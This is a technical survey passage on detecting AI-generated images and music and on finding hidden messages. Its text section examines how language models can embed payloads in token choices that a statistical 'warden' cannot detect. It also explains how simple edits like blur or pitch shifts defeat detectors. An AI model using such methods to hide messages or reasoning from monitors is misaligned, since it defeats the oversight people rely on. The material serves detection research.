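### Accuracy on newer generators

The table compares detectors that use spectral information. The figures for Li and colleagues are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracies on real and generated pictures.

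| Detector | Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Photographs and autoencoder copies of them | Nine benchmarks | 97.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | Photographs, one GAN and one diffusion model | AIGCDetectBench, 17 generators | 97.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | The same | AIGIBench, 25 sources | 85.1% |
| Roy and Minu | Photographs and five generators | The same five generators | 85.5% |
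| Ding and colleagues | AIGI-26, 26 generators | The same 26 generators | 88.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | The same | DailyBench, 7 generators | 69.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | The same | Treasure-37, 37 generators | 68.3% |

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a neural network on only the Fourier spectra of pictures. The network missed about 18% of the generated pictures, even though they came from the same five generators as the training data. Roy and Minu had first resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail that a spectral test depends on.

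A detector's average accuracy can hide complete failures on some image sources. On AIGIBench, the detector by Fu and colleagues was right about 93% or 94% of the time for many generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Its accuracy was 45.5% for DALL-E 3, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 54.7% for pictures from an online AI art community.

The hardest recent test is *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 126,600 pictures from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026, plus an equal number of real pictures of similar subjects. Ding and colleagues ran 15 published detectors on it as released. Most had an accuracy close to 50%, and the best reached 55.4%. The detectors classified almost everything as real, so they rarely raised false alarms, but three of them caught at most 0.2% of the generated pictures.

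After retraining on 12,660 pictures from the new collection, the detector by Wang, Wang and colleagues caught 86.6% of the generated pictures, up from 9.4%, though its false-positive rate rose from 3.8% to 16.9%. New generators therefore still leave traces, but these differ from the ones older detectors had learned.

Ding and colleagues built a detector with a pixel part and a frequency part. The frequency part alone had an accuracy of 70.6%, the pixel part 80.9%, and both together 88.5%. These results are not a fair test of the rise that Li and colleagues describe, because the frequency part first shrinks each picture to at most 128 pixels on its longer side. Training and testing used crops of 256 by 256 pixels, so the shrinking removed the upper half of the frequencies before the analysis.

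Unfamiliar generators may not fully explain the fall to below 70% on the other two collections, since at least ten of the 37 generators in Treasure-37 also appear in AIGI-26. On Treasure-37, the detector also classified 47.4% of the real pictures as generated. This looks like the cover-source mismatch that affects payload detectors. AIGI-26 may have contributed to the problem because Ding and colleagues cropped and resized its real pictures to standard formats, whereas most generators had produced those sizes directly. A detector could therefore score well on AIGI-26 partly by recognising resized pictures.

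Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, controlled the content of their pictures more carefully. They trained five detectors on human paintings and on pictures in the same ten styles from two older diffusion models. For the test, they used a program to describe 10,000 other human paintings and gave the descriptions to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture, so that the real and generated pictures would show similar subjects in similar styles. The detectors now mistook many generated pictures for human work, although they still seldom flagged real paintings. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images was 43.8 for the human and generated pictures, compared with 24.2 for two random halves of the human set. The generated pictures were therefore still statistically different from the human ones, but the detectors,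 none of which analysed the spectrum, missed that evidence.

### Losses after compression and resizing

Pictures that circulate online have usually gone through JPEG compression and resizing, both of which reduce fine detail. The detector by Li and colleagues still performed well on degraded images from the GenImage benchmark. Lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 60 reduced its score by 2.4 percentage points, halving the width and height reduced it by 1.4 points, and blurring reduced it by at most 3.1 points.

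The rise at the end of the spectrum also remained visible after compression at quality 60. But halving a picture's size removes most of the upper half of its frequencies, including the part where the rise occurs. A detector that loses only 1.4 points on halved pictures must be using other evidence, so its robustness is little evidence that the spectral trace is robust.

Other detectors lost much more accuracy under JPEG compression. The detector by Fu and colleagues fell from 85.1% to 67.2% on AIGIBench and from 97.5% to 73.4% on AIGCDetectBench. They compressed each picture with a probability of 50%, so if accuracy on the uncompressed pictures stayed the same, accuracy on the compressed ones was about 49% on both benchmarks, no better than guessing. However, accuracy was higher, at 78.2% and 86.7%, when they combined compression with blur, cropping and noise, so something other than compression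 may have caused the drop.

Blur was the main weakness of the detector by Ding and colleagues. Blurring over about one pixel lowered its accuracy from 88% to 60%, and blurring over two pixels lowered it close to chance. A picture blurred that much looks soft, but many people would not find it suspicious.

### What the detectors respond to

A detector can correctly classify an image by relying on something other than the generated content. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied inpainting, in which a generator replaces a chosen part of a photograph. Most current inpainting tools send the whole photograph through an autoencoder, so pixels far from the edit also change slightly. The researchers copied the original pixels back everywhere except in the edited region, leaving the generated content unchanged.

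After the exchange, sixteen detectors lost accuracy in proportion to how well they had worked before. Two were commercial services: Hive Moderation's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 54.8%, and Sightengine's from 92.6% to 55.5%. The share of edited pictures that Hive caught fell from 83% to 10%. The size of the edits does not explain the failure. Half of them covered less than about 4% of the picture, but the detectors had easily found edits of the same size before the exchange.

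To find the cause, the researchers made several versions of each picture and gave them to a detector by Corvi and colleagues that relies on frequency traces.

| Version of the picture | Generated content | Background from autoencoder | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainting | Yes | Yes | 89% |
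| Inpainting with the edited region restored | No | Yes | 88% |
| Inpainting with the background restored | Yes | No | 11% |

The detector's verdict tracked almost perfectly whether the pixels had passed through the autoencoder, and hardly depended on the generated content. The spectrum of the background showed the same pattern. Using only the ring curve of the unedited region, a simple classifier distinguished ordinary inpainting from real photographs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941. Restoring the original pixels in that region reduced this to exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

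According to Nebioglu and colleagues, the autoencoder leaves this trace because it discards camera noise, which is too random to fit into a compressed description of the picture. Losing this noise lowers the power at high frequencies. This is compatible with the small rise that Li and colleagues found, since a curve can be too low overall and still turn upwards at the end.

### Why a trace of origin is not a message

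Photographs that only passed through the autoencoder contained no generated content and no message, yet the detector flagged them nine times out of ten. The trace shows that a picture went through a certain kind of processing. This is evidence of origin in a broad sense, and it can matter a great deal in a dispute over whether a photograph is genuine, but it gives no reason to think that the picture carries a hidden message.

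If a picture could equally well have come from any of 26 generators, identifying the right one provides log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. All of these bits concern the picture's origin, and a second picture known to be from the same generator adds none. A payload has to vary with the message, so a pattern that is the same in all of a generator's pictures gives no new information to anyone who already knows the generator.

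The one exception is a sender with access to two generators, who can use the first for a 0 and the second for a 1, much like the sender in Simmons's example who chose between two encryption keys. Each picture then has an ordinary trace, and the order of the traces encodes the message. To detect it, a warden would have to identify which generator made each picture in a series and ask why the generator keeps changing.

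### Can a trace hide a payload or look like one?

In theory, a trace that is identical in every picture cannot hide a payload from a warden who knows the trace, because the warden can subtract it and test what is left. The trace shifts the distributions of innocent and payload-carrying pictures by the same amount, so the relative entropy between them stays the same, apart from small rounding effects.

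Real traces vary with the content of the picture, and that variation can conceal a payload. Suppose a generator's trace gives one frequency a power of about 1,000, with a typical variation of 300 between pictures, while a neighbouring frequency has a power of 10 and varies by 3. Adding 100 to the second frequency would be obvious, but adding 100 to the first would be well within its normal range. A sender could therefore hide information in the strength of the trace. The capacity would be small, since the trace is strong at only a few frequencies, and the square root law would still apply over many pictures.

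A generator's trace is probably mistaken for a payload more often than it conceals one. Both tend to appear as faint, high-frequency patterns, as CycleGAN's hidden signal did, and the same tools respond to both. Ding and colleagues' detector of generated pictures includes a set of filters from the rich models, which other researchers developed to find hidden messages. Removing these filters lowered the detector's accuracy from 88.5% to 83.3%. A payload detector that uses the same filters could therefore react to a picture's origin, as may have happened with the hiding method CRoSS. No published experiment seems to measure directly how often a generator's trace conceals a payload or triggers a false alarm.

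A warden with many pictures from one generator can partly separate the generator's own trace from any hidden signal by averaging the pictures' residuals, as Marra and colleagues did to find the fixed patterns of GANs. After subtracting the average, she can check whether the remaining texture is stronger than in pictures she made herself with the same generator, and whether it changes with something a sender might want to communicate.

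Averaging a generator's outputs can separate its own traces from a hidden payload only if the payload differs from picture to picture. If the generator put the same hidden pattern into every picture, for example to mark its owner, the pattern would appear in the average along with the effects of upsampling. Comparing the generator's outputs with each other could not then distinguish the mark from an unintended effect of the generator's design, though a keyed test could.

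## Sound: planted messages and traces of speech and music generators

Sound is the medium most like images. A digital recording is a row of numbers in which neighbouring values predict each other, so it has a residual and a spectrum. Each channel of CD-quality sound has 44,100 samples per second, and each sample is at one of 65,536 levels. A program could hide 44,100 bits per second in one channel by overwriting the lowest bit of every sample, and nobody would hear the difference at normal volume. But most sound shared online has been compressed by discarding inaudible detail, which is where a sender would most like to hide a message.

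### Spectrograms and masking

The spectrum of a whole song shows which frequencies it contains but not when they occur. A spectrogram shows both. To make one, software cuts the recording into short, usually overlapping frames, computes a spectrum for each, and places the spectra side by side, with brightness showing power. Longer frames separate closer frequencies but show less precisely when a sound occurs. At CD quality, a frame of 16,384 samples lasts 0.37 seconds and separates frequencies about 2.7 Hz apart, while a frame of 512 samples lasts 0.012 seconds and separates frequencies about 86 Hz apart. Long frames are therefore better for finding a faint steady tone, and short ones for finding a click.

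A loud tone makes quieter sounds inaudible if they are at nearby frequencies or follow within a fraction of a second. This is called masking. MP3 encoders exploit it by storing masked frequencies less precisely, and a sender can hide changes in the same frequencies. Masking happens in the ear, so a spectrogram can still show the changes, but the warden has to tell them apart from the errors that MP3 compression leaves in the same places.

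Hearing is also fairly insensitive to phase, the point in its cycle at which a wave begins. Phase coding divides a recording into segments and sets the phase of certain frequencies a quarter-cycle forward or back, depending on the bit. *An Improved Phase Coding Audio Steganography Algorithm* (2024) describes a test for one such scheme, which counts, for each candidate frequency, the segments whose phase is within 0.05 radians of a quarter-cycle in either direction. If phases in a recording with no hidden message are evenly spread, only about 3% of segments should be that close, while a frequency that carries the message in every segment should score near 100%. Because the scheme had no secret key, the tester had to try only 25 settings and could then read the whole message. A key that scattered the message would have spread the same evidence over many frequencies.

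After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, 50.4% of the bits recovered from this payload were wrong, which is no better than guessing. Halving the sampling rate and then restoring it had the same effect, because halving removes the top of the spectrum, near which the scheme had put its payload.

### Messages in compressed files and calls

A sender who expects the sound to be compressed can hide the message during compression. An MP3 encoder converts each frame of sound into frequency coefficients, divides them by a step size and rounds the results. Larger steps need fewer bits but cause larger errors, so the encoder increases the step until the frame fits its bit limit. The program MP3Stego makes the encoder keep increasing the step until the number of bits is also even, to hide a 0, or odd, to hide a 1. The sound hardly changes, but the step sizes become more irregular.

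*Spec-ResNet* (2019) describes two tests that exploit such side effects. One measures how much the step size changes between neighbouring frames. The other compresses the file again and compares how many spare bits the encoder had before and after. The recompressed copy stands in for the missing original, as a shrunken copy of the image did in Ker's test. Such tests work well on programs that hide messages in the same part of the file, so *Spec-ResNet* proposes a more general detector, a neural network that examines spectrograms.

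Cover-source mismatch also occurs in sound. *Multi-layer architecture for efficient steganalysis of Undermp3cover in multi-encoder scenario* (2017) notes that MP3 encoders differ enough to affect detection. One remedy is to give the detector extra measurements that identify the encoder.

Internet calls use speech codecs that compress audio much more heavily. For each short frame, the codec picks entries from a fixed codebook to describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. Quantization index modulation, a common hiding method, divides the codebook into two halves and picks the best entry from one half for a 0 and from the other for a 1. The chosen entry is often second best, but the difference in the decoded speech is too small for ordinary audio tests to detect. Detectors therefore examine the sequence of entries. Successive entries are related because a speaker's mouth moves smoothly,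 and hiding a message weakens that relationship.

Hemis, Kheddar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis*, used a network that treats frames as points and links those close together in time. On ten-second clips, its accuracy rose with the share of available positions that the message used:

| Share of positions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95.17% |
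| 40% | 99.68% |
| 80% or more | 100% |

These are high rates for a known hiding method, but if few calls carried messages, most alarms at the lowest payload would probably still be false. A warden could do much better by combining the results from the 60 such clips in a ten-minute call, unless an unusual voice or a noisy line caused the detector to make the same mistake throughout the call.

### Where the peaks in generated music come from

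Many music generators upsample with transposed convolution, which copies the spectrum just as it does in images. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, worked out what this does to sound. Inside the network, signals usually have an average well above or below zero, which appears in the spectrum as a tall peak at 0 Hz. Each upsampling layer copies that peak to higher frequencies. If a layer raises the sampling rate from 1,000 to 8,000 per second, its output can contain frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, and peaks appear at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. In general, upsampling by a factor of k gives

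number of peaks = ⌊k/2⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Later layers copy the peaks from earlier ones. Meta's EnCodec, which many music generators use to produce the final sound, upsamples by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. That allows 161 peaks, spaced 150 Hz apart when the output has 48,000 samples per second.

As in image generators, the filters that follow are usually too short to remove these peaks. A filter with equal weights and exactly the right length would remove every peak except the one at 0 Hz, but training is unlikely to produce such a filter.

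This account implies that the peaks' positions depend on the network's design and not on what it has learned. To test this, the researchers trained another codec, DAC, four times. They trained it once on each of two music collections and twice on a third, using different random starting weights for those two runs. The peaks' heights varied slightly, but their positions were the same each time.

Their detector follows directly from the theory:

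1. Average the spectrum over the whole track, so that the melody blurs into a smooth slope.
2. Subtract the local minima, which leaves a residual containing mostly peaks.
3. Keep a band such as 5 to 16 kHz, where there is little melody and MP3 compression has not yet removed everything.
4. Give the result to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up the values with a learned weight for each frequency.

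The detector correctly classified 99.87% of real tracks and at least 99.68% of copies that had passed through one of three open-source networks. It also caught every test track from Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, the commercial generators in its training data. Among versions it had not trained on, it caught 99.9% of tracks from an older Suno but only 39.8% from Udio 32. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio had changed its architecture. A much larger neural detector caught 96% of the Udio 32 tracks, so they must contain other traces.

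Speech generators with the same kind of layer should leave similar peaks. Designers can reduce the effect by choosing suitable filter sizes, as they did for MelGAN, a network that turns spectrograms into sound.

### Changes of pitch and speed

A classifier with one weight per frequency fails if the peaks move. Raising the pitch by one semitone multiplies every frequency by about 1.06, so a peak at 9,000 Hz moves to about 9,535 Hz, where the classifier has learned a different weight.

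In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) retrained the published detector on music from ten generators. It missed 2.8% of AI tracks, 12.3% after MP3 compression, and 93.6% after pitch changes of one or two semitones combined with a 10% change in speed. Most listeners would accept the altered tracks as normal music. *The AI music arms race* (2025) reports that resampling to 22.05 kHz also easily defeats a commercial detector.

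Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a study co-written by Deezer researchers, fixed much of the problem for speed changes. If a track plays at α times its normal speed, every frequency f becomes αf, and

log(αf) = log f + log α

On a logarithmic scale, all the peaks therefore move by the same distance and keep their pattern. The new detector slides a learned template along this scale to find the best match. With 1,920 steps per octave, a 10% increase in speed shifts the pattern by about 264 steps. The position of the match also gives the speed change, with an average error of 0.0004 in α.

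On tracks from Suno v5, random speed changes cut the original detector's F1 from 0.998 to 0.008. After training on speed-changed tracks, the original detector reached 0.675 and the new one 0.986. But pitch shifting without a change in duration reduced the new detector's F1 to 0.279, because such a shift first stretches the sound, which alters the strength of the peaks. The new detector's area under the curve stayed at 0.963, so it still ranked most AI tracks above most human ones, and a different threshold would have caught many more of them. A platform could set that threshold only if it knew which manipulation to expect.

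Liu and colleagues instead suggest bringing out the peaks by taking the Fourier transform of the spectrum itself. Regularly spaced peaks then reinforce each other, as a regular wave does in an ordinary transform. This could suit a blind test, because the tester need not know the spacing in advance. Speeding up a track by 10%, for example, would widen the spacing from 150 to 165 Hz but leave it regular.

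### Unfamiliar generators and human music

*MUSEBENCH* also tests detectors on generators left out of their training data, and on 8,672 human-made tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when modern music generators did not yet exist. The table compares the published Deezer method with three neural detectors. ResNet18 and AST take spectrograms as input. RawNet2 works on the waveform and comes from research on verifying speakers and detecting fake voices.

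| Detector | AI tracks missed | Missed from hardest unfamiliar generator | Unfamiliar human tracks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 97.3% | 5.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 71.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 7.4% | 20.2% |
| RawNet2 | 3.8% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

ResNet18 looks nearly perfect when the human music comes from the same source as its training data, but it flags most human music from another source as artificial. It had probably learned to recognise the human recordings in its training set and treated anything else as artificial. An evaluation with new generators but the same human music would not have revealed this.

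The Deezer method, by contrast, rarely flags human music, but without training examples it missed more than 90% of tracks from Riffusion, Stable Audio Open and Google's Lyria RealTime. It missed only 3.4% from MusicGen and 0.5% from MAGNeT. Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors may transfer between those two generators because the two share training data. For the Deezer detector, a more likely reason is that both generators use EnCodec to produce their sound, since Afchar and colleagues found the same peaks whatever music they trained on.

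A good speech detector may not work on music. Resemble AI, a commercial service known mainly for detecting fake voices, flagged 70.8% of human tracks in a subset of *MUSEBENCH* as generated and missed 35.3% of the generated ones. These results are little evidence of its accuracy on speech.

### Deezer's labels

The streaming service Deezer has used such a detector on a large scale. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Between January 2025 and August 2026, it detected over 42 million such tracks and removed them from recommendations. It labels albums that contain them and plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of 2026.

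Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told TechRadar in *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that plain signal processing can find the traces of most generators. *AI-Music Detection* (2025), the notes that accompany the researchers' code, describes the published method as only one component of the tool in use, which has several unpublished layers. Deezer has applied for patents on two detection methods. It says that it can extend the tool to detect almost any generator if it has examples, and that it has made progress on detecting generated music without them.

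Deezer's *AI music detector* reports that the tool misses 2 tracks in 1,000 and falsely flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 authentic songs. Deezer's page for business customers, *Detect AI music*, repeats the false-alarm figure. Neither page describes the recordings behind these figures, gives the number with altered pitch or speed, or names the generators they came from.

If the figures are right, nearly all of the tool's alarms would be correct, unlike in a search for rare payloads, because AI tracks are so common. On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Liu and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 5.6% for the published method on unfamiliar human music, which would mean about 5,000 wrongly flagged tracks. The comparison is probably unfair to Deezer, because Liu and colleagues did not have the unpublished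 layers and tested ten-second excerpts, which leave more melody in the average spectrum than whole tracks do. Still, the gap is large enough that the claimed rate needs an independent test.

A label also does not show how AI was used in a song. Moussallam explains that the tool measures the strength of AI "markers" but cannot distinguish those in the voice from those in the instruments. A musician who wrote a song and used AI for part of the recording could therefore receive the same label as someone who generated thousands of tracks with a script. The published method missed 36.8% of human compositions that an AI model had remixed, so some songs made partly with AI may go unlabelled.

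### What neural codecs remove and add

A neural codec such as EnCodec is a network that compresses sound into discrete tokens. The encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec finds the closest entry in a learned codebook, subtracts it from the list, finds the closest match for the remainder in a second codebook, and so on. The tokens are the positions of the chosen entries. A decoder generates a new waveform from the tokens.

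At 24 kilobits per second and 150 steps per second, each step has 160 bits, enough to select one entry from each of 16 codebooks with 1,024 entries. An uncompressed recording with 48,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample has at least 32 times as much data. Changing a sample by one level will almost never change which codebook entry is closest, so a message in the lowest bits disappears. Any payload that survives has to share the 24,000 bits per second with the sound.

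Watermarks face the same obstacle. Many are trained to withstand ordinary processing, but a codec can still severely disrupt them when it encodes, rounds and regenerates the sound, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). One response is to put the watermark into the codec's own representation of the sound. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares such a watermark with AudioSeal and WavMark, which alter the waveform. The latent watermark deteriorated more gradually when sound passed through EnCodec repeatedly or at low bitrates, and it also carried over to DAC, a codec not used in its training. Random changes of the same size survived less well, so the network had learned which changes the codec preserves. *NeuMark* (2026) spreads a 16-bit message over several layers of a speech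 codec's tokens and reports much better survival than earlier methods.

A warden could therefore remove many hidden messages by passing recordings through a neural codec, but not messages designed to survive it. The codec would also add its own peaks. In the tests by Afchar and colleagues, the "synthetic" tracks from open-source networks were human recordings passed through those networks, and the detector flagged nearly all of them. If phone or streaming services adopt neural codecs for compression, detectors that rely on the peaks may label human performances as AI-generated, much as image detectors flagged photographs that had only been through an autoencoder.

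Many music generators work with codec tokens. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) explains that one network, often similar to a language model, composes a sequence of tokens, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. The first network cannot set individual samples, so it has no direct way to hide a message in their lowest bits. But it could hide one in its choice between equally suitable tokens. A test designed for altered waveforms would probably miss this message, because the decoder would produce the sound in the usual way.

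## Text: word statistics, watermarks and invisible characters

Text has no faint layer for a tester to amplify. A music generator's tokens pass through a decoder that turns them into a waveform, but a chatbot's words reach the reader as they are. A pixel's brightness can change from 128 to 129 without anyone noticing, but any substitute for "late", such as "delayed", is a different word that the reader sees just as clearly. The nearest equivalent to contrast enhancement is using a language model to measure how unusual each word choice is.

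The lack of small changes also limits how much senders can hide. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* lists low capacity as an open problem, because the smallest unit a sender can change carries far more meaning than a pixel. Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, measured just under one bit per token for an efficient existing method. At that rate, a reply of 650 tokens (roughly 500 words) can hide about 80 characters of plain text. The small grey square in the introduction held about 500 characters.

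### Surprisal as the residual

Surprisal can take the place of an image's residual. If a language model gives probability p to the token that comes next, the surprisal of that token, in bits, is

s = −log₂ p

Some positions are harder to predict than others, so the tester also needs to know how much surprisal to expect. This is the entropy at that position, the average surprisal of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

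H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The difference s − H behaves like a residual. If the model wrote the text by sampling from these probabilities, the difference averages zero over a long text, whatever the subject.

The table works through a short sentence with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Expected surprisal (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
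| train | 1/64 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| was | 1/4 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| late | 1/2 | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| again | 1/16 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The average surprisal is 16/5, or 3.2 bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of that average. Here it is about 9.2, so the average surprisal is roughly what it would be if the model were choosing among nine equally likely tokens each time.

The fourth word had four candidates: "late" with probability 1/2, "delayed" with 1/4, and "full" and "empty" with 1/8 each. If a payload makes all four equally common, the average surprisal at that position rises from 1.75 bits to (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. Individual surprisals have a standard deviation of about 0.83 bits, so one sentence is too short to reveal the payload reliably. Over five such positions, the average has a standard error of 0.37 bits, and a shift of half a bit could easily be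 chance. Over 100 positions, the standard error is 0.083 bits, and the shift is six times as large.

If hiding the payload didn't change the proportions, so that "late" still appeared half the time, the average would stay at 1.75 bits however much text the warden collected. Hiding of this kind is perfectly secure, and language models make it possible.

The calculation also assumes that the warden has the right probabilities, which requires the suspect's model, sampling settings and prompt. In subliminal learning, the system prompt alone made a clear difference to the number lists. When Fleshman ran the same models on two types of graphics chip, the next-token distributions differed by a total variation of 0.8% to 1.4%. By Pinsker's inequality, a difference of 1% per token means a relative entropy of at least 2 nats over 10,000 tokens. A very sensitive test might therefore raise an alarm just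 because the suspect's chip differs from the warden's.

### Detectors trained on planted messages

Most researchers train a neural network to distinguish texts with planted messages from texts without them. The survey covers 60 such detectors published since 2019. Some model the usual order of words, some look for odd short phrases, and others examine relationships between distant words or between posts and their authors. Most recent detectors build on BERT, an older language model. Only five of the 60 can use large language models. One of these prompts ChatGPT with up to 32 labelled examples to classify whether a new sentence contains a message.

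The usual test data are seriously flawed because a detector can score well just by recognising machine-written text. Of the 60 detectors, 46 used Twitter posts, 43 film reviews and 31 news articles. Researchers generally take human-written sentences as the innocent examples, then give the beginnings of those sentences to a language model, which continues them with a hidden message. The two groups therefore differ in their authors as well as their payloads. The comparison of CRoSS pictures with photographs had the same problem.

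*A Character-based Diffusion Embedding Algorithm* (2025) shows how misleading this could be. It compared five ways of hiding messages in text from the language model XLNet, and one neural detector detected each one more than 90% of the time. But one of the five was Discop, which the survey lists as leaving the model's distribution unchanged. If the implementation was correct, no test could distinguish Discop's text from ordinary XLNet text. The detector had probably learned to tell XLNet's writing from human writing.

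Security proofs do not rule this out, because they compare text containing a message only with text the same model produces by ordinary random sampling, as *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) explains.

Fleshman made the fairer comparison, in which three models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters) wrote comments on news articles with and without hidden messages. His own hiding scheme should match the model's distribution almost exactly. As a control, he tested a scheme that rounds probabilities so coarsely that it distorts them. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for a fine-tuned RoBERTa network. Of the four detectors that saw only the text, it did best on the control.

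| Text compared with ordinary samples | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman's scheme | 0.503 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| Coarsely rounded scheme | 0.515 | 0.585 | 0.570 |

The first row is weaker evidence for the scheme than it looks, because the second row, the control, shows that the detector is weak. Even with a known distortion to find, it did little better than guessing, and on Gemma the difference could have been chance. The control used only 200 texts of each kind, compared with 2,000 for the first row, so more training data might have helped. A recurrent network of the kind that scored above 90% on XLNet's text never detected the coarse scheme.

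Access to the sender's model helped more. Fleshman used that model to calculate the surprisal and rank of each token and the entropy at each position, and gave these values to simpler classifiers. The classifiers detected the coarse scheme in all three models' text, with an AUC of up to 0.67. This is still poor for a single comment. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the average score of 25 comments with messages would differ from the average score of 25 without by about three standard deviations of such an average. On Fleshman's own scheme, the AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.52.

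Hidden messages can also be detected without subtle statistics. According to the survey, most experimental systems stop writing as soon as the message is complete, so the text breaks off abruptly. Making text more fluent can also make it easier to detect, because text that is more predictable than normal is unusual. However, normal perplexity does not rule out a hidden message. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) argues that a model can hide large payloads while its perplexity stays within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

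The survey found no agreement on which datasets, language models or detectors to use, so accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. No one seems to have run large tests on unfamiliar hiding methods for text, as Sun and colleagues did for images. Image detectors did badly in those tests, so a text detector's high score on the method it was trained on is weak evidence of how well it would detect other methods.

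### Rounding errors in provably secure schemes

A proof of perfect security usually assumes exact probabilities, but computers round them. Suppose a scheme stores probabilities in 12 bits, which allows 4,096 steps. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is smaller than one step, so it is rounded either down to zero and never appears, or up to one step and appears about 24 times as often as it should. Finer rounding reduces this error but does not eliminate it. Fleshman calculated that a scheme with 32 bits can never produce certain Qwen2.5 tokens whose probabilities add up to about 1.7 in a million.

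Cao, Wang and Hu turned this flaw into a test in 2026, which Fleshman describes and repeats:

1. Choose a very low probability as the threshold.
2. Use the sender's model to calculate E, the number of tokens below the threshold that exact sampling should produce in a text of this length.
3. Count how many there are, O.
4. Divide the difference by its typical size, which gives roughly z = (E − O)/√E.

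A positive z means too few rare tokens, and a negative z means too many. With a threshold of 2⁻²⁴, each rare token has a probability below about 1 in 17 million, but the vocabulary contains so many that exact sampling should have produced about 74 in Fleshman's 880,000 tokens. A scheme that never produced any would have a z of 74/√74, or about 8.6.

| Source of the text | Below 2⁻¹⁶ | Below 2⁻²⁴ | Below 2⁻³² |
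|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman's scheme | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Scheme with 32-bit rounding | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Scheme with 16-bit rounding | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Scheme with 12-bit rounding | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, no message | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

The test easily detects coarse rounding, but the result for 32 bits is borderline. It also flags ordinary text, as the last row shows. That text comes from the default sampler in Hugging Face's widely used software, which adds up probabilities with limited precision and so misses many of the rarest tokens. It produced roughly 20 of them instead of the expected 74, which gives the score of 6.4. A warden who expected exact sampling would wrongly accuse everyone who uses this software of hiding information.

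She should therefore take her reference distribution from the software that suspects actually use. That would also change the verdict on Fleshman's scheme. By the same calculation, the scheme produced about 60 of these rare tokens, close to the number expected from accurate sampling but three times as many as the default sampler produced. With this much text, a sender who claimed to be using the default software could stand out by producing too many rare tokens. Fleshman's proof still holds, because it compares the scheme with accurate sampling.

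Rounding also causes problems for senders, because in many provably secure schemes the receiver has to recalculate the sender's probabilities exactly. Fleshman tested two such schemes and found that neither delivered a single message when the sender and receiver used different graphics chips. Very high numerical precision fixed this on the chips he tried, but it changed the text slightly. A warden with both high-precision and normal versions of the model could compare how probable each comment was under the two, and the evidence built up over many comments. Fleshman designed his own scheme to tolerate mismatches between chips, so a warden cannot count on them to stop hidden messages.

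### What the spectrum of surprisal separates

The surprisals of successive tokens form a sequence of numbers, so a tester can compute their spectrum, as with a row of pixels. *FACE* (2023) used such spectra to measure how closely generated text resembles human text. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used them in a method called FourierGPT to detect machine-written text. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025) describes a test for repeating patterns in a single document that gives a confidence level for each pattern.

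A detector can also recognise the rhythm of machine text without a Fourier transform. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) measures how sharply entropy rises and falls from token to token, relative to the text's overall level. On four datasets, the fluctuations were mildest in human text, sharper in text that a model wrote without instructions, and sharpest in text that it wrote under instructions.

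Plain averages separate human text from machine text less well. In 200 samples examined in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human text had an average perplexity of 40.0 (standard deviation 19.3) under the small model GPT-2, and machine text averaged 30.2 (standard deviation 12.2). If the values follow bell curves, the machine text would be more predictable than the human text in only about two out of three pairs. The file-compression program gzip separated them better. By the same calculation, the machine text would be harder to compress in about four out of five pairs, though a difference in length could explain part of this.

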